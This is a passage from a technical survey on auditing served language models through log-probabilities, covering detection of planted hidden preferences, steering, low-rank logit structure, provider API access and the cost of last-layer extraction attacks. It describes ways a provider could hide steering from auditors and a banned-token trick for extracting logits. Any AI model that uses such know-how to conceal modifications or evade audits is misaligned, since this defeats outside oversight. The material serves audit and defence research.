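A second auditing program, AuditBench Investigator, found the preferences less often, but on Llama the prefix still raised its success rate from 13% to 30% for the owl and from 17% to 67% for Fanta. After one owl model was trained on unrelated maths problems, Petri with the prefix still found the preference 93% of the time, down from 100%.

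Talaei and colleagues explain the results with a theory about the logit shift Δ, the difference between the suspect and base models' logprobs, up to a constant. For small shifts, training the prefix is roughly the same as minimising the squared error in Δ, weighted by each token's probability. They assume the hidden preference occupies a few strong directions of Δ, and that other training effects, which help to conceal it, are spread over many weak ones. For the owl model, the top eight directions held 86% of the preference signal but 51% of the total variation.

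The weighting formula drops a term that is negligible only when no token has a large probability. Language models often give one token most of the probability, so the theory is a rough guide at best.

Limited capacity also can't explain all of the prefix's advantage. Talaei and colleagues tried LoRA adapters of every size from rank 1 to rank 256 for the Fanta preference, and Petri's success rate never exceeded 47%. They suggest that the prefix works because it takes the same form as the system prompt that created the preference. A large enough prefix would be an almost perfect solution if it matched that prompt's internal vectors.

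This explanation makes the method less promising for steering, because steering doesn't come from a system prompt. An auditor could instead train a single vector so that adding it at one layer of the reference model matches the served model's logprobs. If adding the same vector also matched the logprobs for new prompts, steering would become more plausible.

All the reported tests start from a model with a planted preference, so they don't measure how often the procedure would wrongly flag a harmlessly fine-tuned model. False positives are a real risk, because about a quarter of the audit sessions ended with a report of a preference for nuclear energy that nobody had planted.

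The method requires the base model's weights and the suspect's output logits. The suspect also has to supply probabilities for text it didn't produce, because the adapted copy writes its own responses during training. The method would suit auditing a company that serves an open-weight model, but not auditing a closed model whose base is secret. The paper leaves adapting the method to ordinary APIs as an open problem.

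### The extended logit matrix

The ordinary logit matrix describes only the next token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) defines a larger matrix that covers longer continuations. Each row stands for a history h, and each column pairs a future f with a token z. Each entry is the centred logit of z after the model has read h followed by f.

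The width of W does not limit the rank of this matrix. Each row joins the outputs for many futures. Every output lies in the logit subspace, but its position there can depend on h and f in any way, so any low-rank structure must come from the network as a whole.

Golowich and colleagues found approximate low-rank structure in several open models. They built matrices from up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, keeping the 50 most probable tokens for each future. For OLMo 7B, the i-th singular value fell roughly in proportion to i^(−α), with α about 0.54. If α is above 0.5, a matrix of fixed rank can approximate the full matrix to a given accuracy however large the full matrix grows. An untrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo had an α of only 0.37.

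Steering could change this matrix in a way it can't change the ordinary one. Golowich and colleagues prove that a model whose extended matrix has an exactly low rank is equivalent to a simple linear network. In that network, each new token multiplies a hidden state by a matrix, and the logits are a linear function of the state.

Suppose the state is a single number x, the logits of two tokens are x and −x, and appending a certain token halves the state. The row for an empty future followed by that one-token future is

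x · (1, −1, 0.5, −0.5)

If steering adds 1 to the state after every token, the row becomes

x · (1, −1, 0.5, −0.5) + (0, 0, 1, −1)

where x is now the steered state after the history. The first two entries, which are the ordinary next-token logits, still lie on the old line. The whole row does not.

The same holds for a linear network of any width. Steering contributes one vector that depends on the futures but not on the history, so it adds at most one dimension to the space of rows.

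One extra dimension would be hard to see in a real model, whose extended matrix is only approximately low-rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) found that the average error of low-rank approximations for OLMo 2 1B was inversely proportional to about the tenth root of the rank. At that rate, halving the error takes roughly 1,000 times the rank, so an auditor has no sharp drop to compare with the reference.

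An auditor might instead check whether the linear relations between histories still hold in the served model. This would probably fail too, because the first paper found that such relations largely carry over from one trained model to another. If a different model can nearly pass the test, the test is unlikely to catch a steered copy of the same model. Comparing the rows directly with those of the reference would be a better test, but neither paper tests a steered model. The number of requests is also large, since 1,000 histories and 1,000 futures already require a million.

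### When the statistics miss steering or misattribute a shift

A provider can limit steering to certain topics, as with paid placement, and repeated calls with the prompt "x" will then not reveal it. The trained-in preferences in *Distill to Detect* were easier to find because they slightly changed the probabilities on unrelated prompts too. If the steering is active on 1% of the prompts an auditor might choose, they need about 300 varied prompts for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once.

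Logprob tracking also misses steering that was present from the first day. To detect it, the auditor needs the original weights or an earlier recording from a trusted source.

A hidden prompt may also cause a displacement that the auditor finds. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that a hidden prompt almost surely can't reproduce a steered activation exactly. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points, and adding a steering vector almost surely gives an activation that isn't one of them. Even if someone chooses the vector so that the steered activation matches another prompt's activation at one token, the two activations almost surely differ at the next token.

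This result is of little direct use to an auditor. Mishra and colleagues treat activations as exact real numbers, while an API returns rounded and noisy logprobs. A prompt that produces activations close to the steered ones could shift the logprobs in a way the auditor can't distinguish from steering.

However, the same hidden system prompt would have to match the effect of steering on all the auditor's prompts. The auditor can therefore run the reference model with likely system prompts and with likely steering vectors, and check which best reproduces the displacements on prompts not used for the fit. This can make steering the best available explanation, but it can't rule out a system prompt that the auditor hasn't tried.

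Logprobs can't show whether a model was steered or fine-tuned. Camargo argues that outputs alone can't separate a logit policy from a different model, and this argument holds exactly for steering. Turner and colleagues describe steering vectors as "virtual bias terms", and a provider can turn one into a real bias term by storing the vector in the weights of the layer where it acts. If the original steering added that vector at every position, the edited model computes the same function and returns identical logprobs.

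## Which log-probabilities providers still return

All the statistics in the previous section need logprobs from the served model. In 2026, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that APIs expose token probabilities less and less often, presumably to stop people from stealing model parameters and reconstructing hidden prompts. An auditor can still get a short list of logprobs from many services, but often not from a company's newest closed model.

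### How OpenAI and Google responded in 2024

Carlini and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack, to prevent it or make it more expensive. They don't describe the changes in detail, but say they are similar to the defences their paper suggests. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) write that OpenAI appeared to be relying on logits being slow to recover without logprobs. This would fit a change that kept the logit bias but stopped it from affecting the returned logprobs.

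Finlayson and colleagues estimated how much slower this is for a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000. With logprobs, each full output takes 25,000 calls, and recovering the whole logit subspace costs $512. Without logprobs, they estimated 800,000 calls per output and $16,384 for the subspace. The second estimate is probably too low for the method they describe, a binary search that halves the range of possible values with each call. Narrowing the range from a width of 100 to a width of 0.000001 takes 27 calls, not the eight implied by their estimate, so the subspace would cost about $55,000. The best method that Carlini and colleagues found would take about 370,000 calls per output, at lower precision. That is still about 15 times as many calls as with logprobs, and an honest auditor would have to pay for them too.

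OpenAI had blocked a similar method in 2023. Its API had returned logprobs for prompt tokens, so one long prompt gave values at every position. According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI then stopped customers from repeating the prompt and requesting logprobs in the same call, though each option still worked alone.

Their paper lists several further defences, which differ in how much they leave for an auditor:

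| Defence | Effect on extraction | What the auditor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the logit bias | Blocks all their methods | The top few logprobs |
| Allow a bias or logprobs, but not both in one request | Makes extraction about ten times as expensive | The top few logprobs, and full vectors at a higher price |
| Limit the number of biased requests per prompt | Stops the customer from measuring d tokens on one prompt | The top few logprobs |
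| Add noise to the logits | Blocks extraction if there is enough noise | Averages over many calls, if the noise is different each time |
| Add a wide nonlinear layer before the logits | Removes the softmax bottleneck | The top few logprobs, but no subspace to test |

The last defence requires a new layer wider than the vocabulary, so with 100,000 tokens the final matrix alone would have more than 10 billion weights.

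Carlini and colleagues also suggest replacing the logit bias with a list of banned tokens. They say this would prevent their attack, but that depends on how long the list can be and whether the server computes the logprobs before or after applying the bans. Suppose an API returns five logprobs, computed after the bans. A customer who bans the top four tokens sees the fifth again, along with four new ones. The customer can use the fifth as the reference token and work down the vocabulary four tokens at a time. A limit of 300 banned tokens would stop the customer at the 305th token, well short of a typical model's width, but an unlimited list would let the customer reach the whole vocabulary.

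### What the main providers return

Whether OpenAI's newest models return logprobs depends on reasoning, the hidden text that a model generates before its reply. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove all logprob options from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, doesn't accept that setting, and neither does GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers get no logprobs from either. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do accept it, which implies that they can return logprobs when they don't reason.

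Even when an auditor can switch reasoning off, the logprobs come from a mode that many customers don't use. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, defaults to "medium" reasoning effort. A change to the weights should appear in both modes if the same weights serve both, but steering applied only to reasoning requests would not change these logprobs.

OpenAI has not always made clear which models support logprobs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported that GPT-5.1 returned five logprobs per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one and gave a server error when asked for two or more. A user later reported that GPT-5.4 had started returning 20, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The users couldn't tell whether OpenAI had withdrawn the feature or broken it, and an auditor whose logprobs suddenly disappear faces the same uncertainty.

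A post in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, claims, without proof, that OpenAI computes the logprobs it returns with a separate softmax that leaves out special tokens. If so, tracking would still work, because leaving tokens out of the sum changes log Z but not the difference between two visible logprobs.

Older models return more logprobs. One user got 20 from GPT-4.1 nano on OpenAI's own API, according to *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*. But OpenAI is retiring many of these models. *Create chat completion*, in OpenAI's API reference, lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and no date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o. The date for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 was 28 September. After these shutdowns, customers of OpenAI's API can't repeat either group's measurement of gpt-3.5-turbo, so it may remain unclear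 whether the model's width is 4,096 or 4,608 unless OpenAI publishes it.

The evidence for the other five companies is older and less direct:

| Company | Logprobs per token | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 8 | Survey by Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 20 | The same survey |
| Mistral | Some of its open-weight models return them on OpenRouter | The same survey |
| Google | None for Gemini through the OpenAI-compatible interface | Undated forum reply about Gemini 2.0 Flash |
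| Anthropic | None | Implied by a 2025 statement from Finlayson and colleagues |

The Google entry comes from a question Jiri_Podivin posted on Google's developer forum, titled *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*. The reply concerned only Google's OpenAI-compatible interface, so Google's own interface may have behaved differently.

The best evidence on logit bias comes from Finlayson and colleagues' 2025 paper on ellipse signatures. They wrote that customers could use logit bias to find the logprob of any token through OpenAI's API, and that they knew of no other major provider that gave such access. This may not apply to OpenAI's newer models, since OpenAI warns that the options a model accepts can vary, particularly among reasoning models.

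### The OpenRouter survey

OpenRouter is a gateway to models at more than 60 providers. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" to all 813 endpoints it listed and got a valid reply from 710. When they repeated the request with logprobs switched on, 164 of the 710 (23%) returned them. Fireworks and Azure gave 5 logprobs, xAI gave 8 and the remaining providers gave 20.

The true share could be somewhat higher or lower. Many of the 103 failures came from rate limits, especially on free models. The share of all listed endpoints that support logprobs would be 20% if none of the failed endpoints did and 33% if all of them did. The survey could also have missed endpoints that require longer replies, because its requests were for a single token of output.

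Chauvin and colleagues ran into such a demand. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began to reject requests for fewer than 16 output tokens, though OpenAI's own API still accepted them. The researchers cite this as an example of how a provider could obstruct tracking, but they have no evidence that OpenAI intended to do so. The error message names the setting "max_output_tokens", which belongs to OpenAI's newer Responses interface, so OpenRouter may just have switched to that interface.

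At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, the minimum of 16 output tokens would raise the cost of hourly tracking requests from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year.

The survey seems to contradict Finlayson and colleagues, who wrote in the same year that OpenAI was "the only major commercial provider" that allowed access to logprobs, and that even this covered only a handful of models and required workarounds. Most of the disagreement comes from what each group counted. The ellipse test needs at least d logprobs for the same prompt, so Finlayson and colleagues had no use for an API that returned 20 and offered no way to get more. Chauvin and colleagues needed only five. They also counted endpoints, many of which belong to smaller companies that host open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen.

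Taken literally, however, the statement was wrong, because xAI is a major commercial provider and all of its available models returned eight logprobs without any workaround.

### Which methods each kind of access allows

An auditor's choice of method depends first on what the API returns:

| Access | Methods it allows | Where an auditor can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs for more than d tokens per prompt | Subspace test, dimension count, ellipse test and displacement of the hidden state | Models the auditor runs, and a few OpenAI models through logit bias in 2025 |
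| The order of hundreds or thousands of tokens | Ranking signature | Models the auditor runs |
| 5 to 20 logprobs | Logprob tracking and comparison with a reference model | 164 OpenRouter endpoints in 2025 |
| The logprob of the sampled token only | Tracking with less information, and rough estimates of the width | GPT-5.2 in the forum users' tests |
| Text, with an adjustable temperature | Near-tie tracking (B3IT) and Model Equality Testing | Many services |
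| Text, with a fixed temperature | Model Equality Testing | GPT-6 Astra |

GPT-6 Astra is in the last row because OpenAI also tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever a model reasons. An auditor therefore can't use temperature 0 to look for near-ties and has to compare samples of text. Model Equality Testing, which does this, was the least accurate of the three methods on TinyChange and needed far more data than logprob tracking.

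An auditor who runs an open-weight model can compute full vectors for the geometric tests, but has little need for the tests because the auditor already knows the model's weights. A company whose service is being audited usually returns at most 20 log-probabilities, too few for any of these tests. The auditor can still use those values to detect changes that the geometric tests can't, including steering and new hidden prompts.

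### Protecting parameters or allowing outside checks

Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for restricting access. A model's width often correlates with its total number of parameters, which companies keep secret for competitive reasons. Companies also cite safety, since attackers may find it easier to break a model they know more about. An attacker might also learn how a provider's fine-tuning service works by checking whether the last layer changes.

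According to the same paper, stealing the last layer has no apparent immediate practical consequences. The paper also leaves open whether the attack is any worse than distillation, in which a competitor can already use ordinary API access to train a copy on the model's outputs.

Finlayson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the benefits of access outweigh the harm. They argue that customers who can detect changes have more reason to trust a provider, and that a competitor who learns the model's width still can't rebuild the model. They also argue that full outputs only make known threats, such as distillation and the reconstruction of hidden prompts, more efficient. This argument is weak, because making an attack more efficient can make it worth attempting.

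Access to logprobs could also help settle lawsuits over harmful outputs if the law required providers to deposit their ellipse with a trusted third party. Finlayson and colleagues, who proposed this scheme in 2025, acknowledge that it works only if the API returns logprobs. The user would also need to have saved the full vectors when the model produced the output.

The two sides disagree less about short lists of logprobs. Twenty logprobs without a logit bias are consistent with almost any subspace, so they reveal next to nothing about W. Researchers have estimated a model's width from even less information, but only with huge numbers of samples and an average error of 23%. A provider could therefore allow tracking at little risk to its parameters. A company that hosts an unmodified open-weight model has no secret parameters to protect, and Chauvin and colleagues hope users will demand logprobs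 for those models in particular. A provider could still treat monitoring queries differently from ordinary ones, whatever access it grants.

### Publishing rankings instead of probabilities

In 2026, Finlayson and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the API returns the top k tokens in order, without their probabilities. The list should be long enough to identify the model by its ranking signature but too short to leak its last layer.

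They tested ranking lengths on a version of Pythia-70m, comparing it with a sibling trained on slightly different data. At k = 370, the sibling could not have produced half of the 100 test rankings, so an auditor with several rankings could easily tell the two models apart. An attacker needed rankings of about 16,000 tokens to steal a copy of W as close to the original as the sibling's matrix. Any k between these values would let an auditor distinguish the models without letting an attacker copy W that closely. They suggest k = d as a cautious choice, which is 512 for this model and 4,096 for Olmo 3 8B.

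A provider might object that setting k = d reveals the model's width, which OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish for gpt-3.5-turbo. The wide range of k that works for Pythia suggests that the provider could use a round number such as 1,000 instead. The upper limit of that range is less certain because it comes from one method of attack, and a better method might extract more from shorter lists.

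Rankings of this length would also miss the smallest updates. After one training step, the feasibility boundary was above d, so a ranking of d tokens from the original model would still be feasible for the updated one. Identifying one token in Olmo's vocabulary takes 17 bits, so a ranking of 4,096 tokens would also add about 8.7 kilobytes for each output token, or over 4 megabytes for a 500-token reply. A provider could reduce the amount of data by returning rankings only on request.

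Published rankings would also help check a claim that weights posted online came from a closed model. Finlayson and colleagues point out that anyone could test a few of the API's rankings against the posted W. If W could not produce those rankings, the weights would not be those of the served model.
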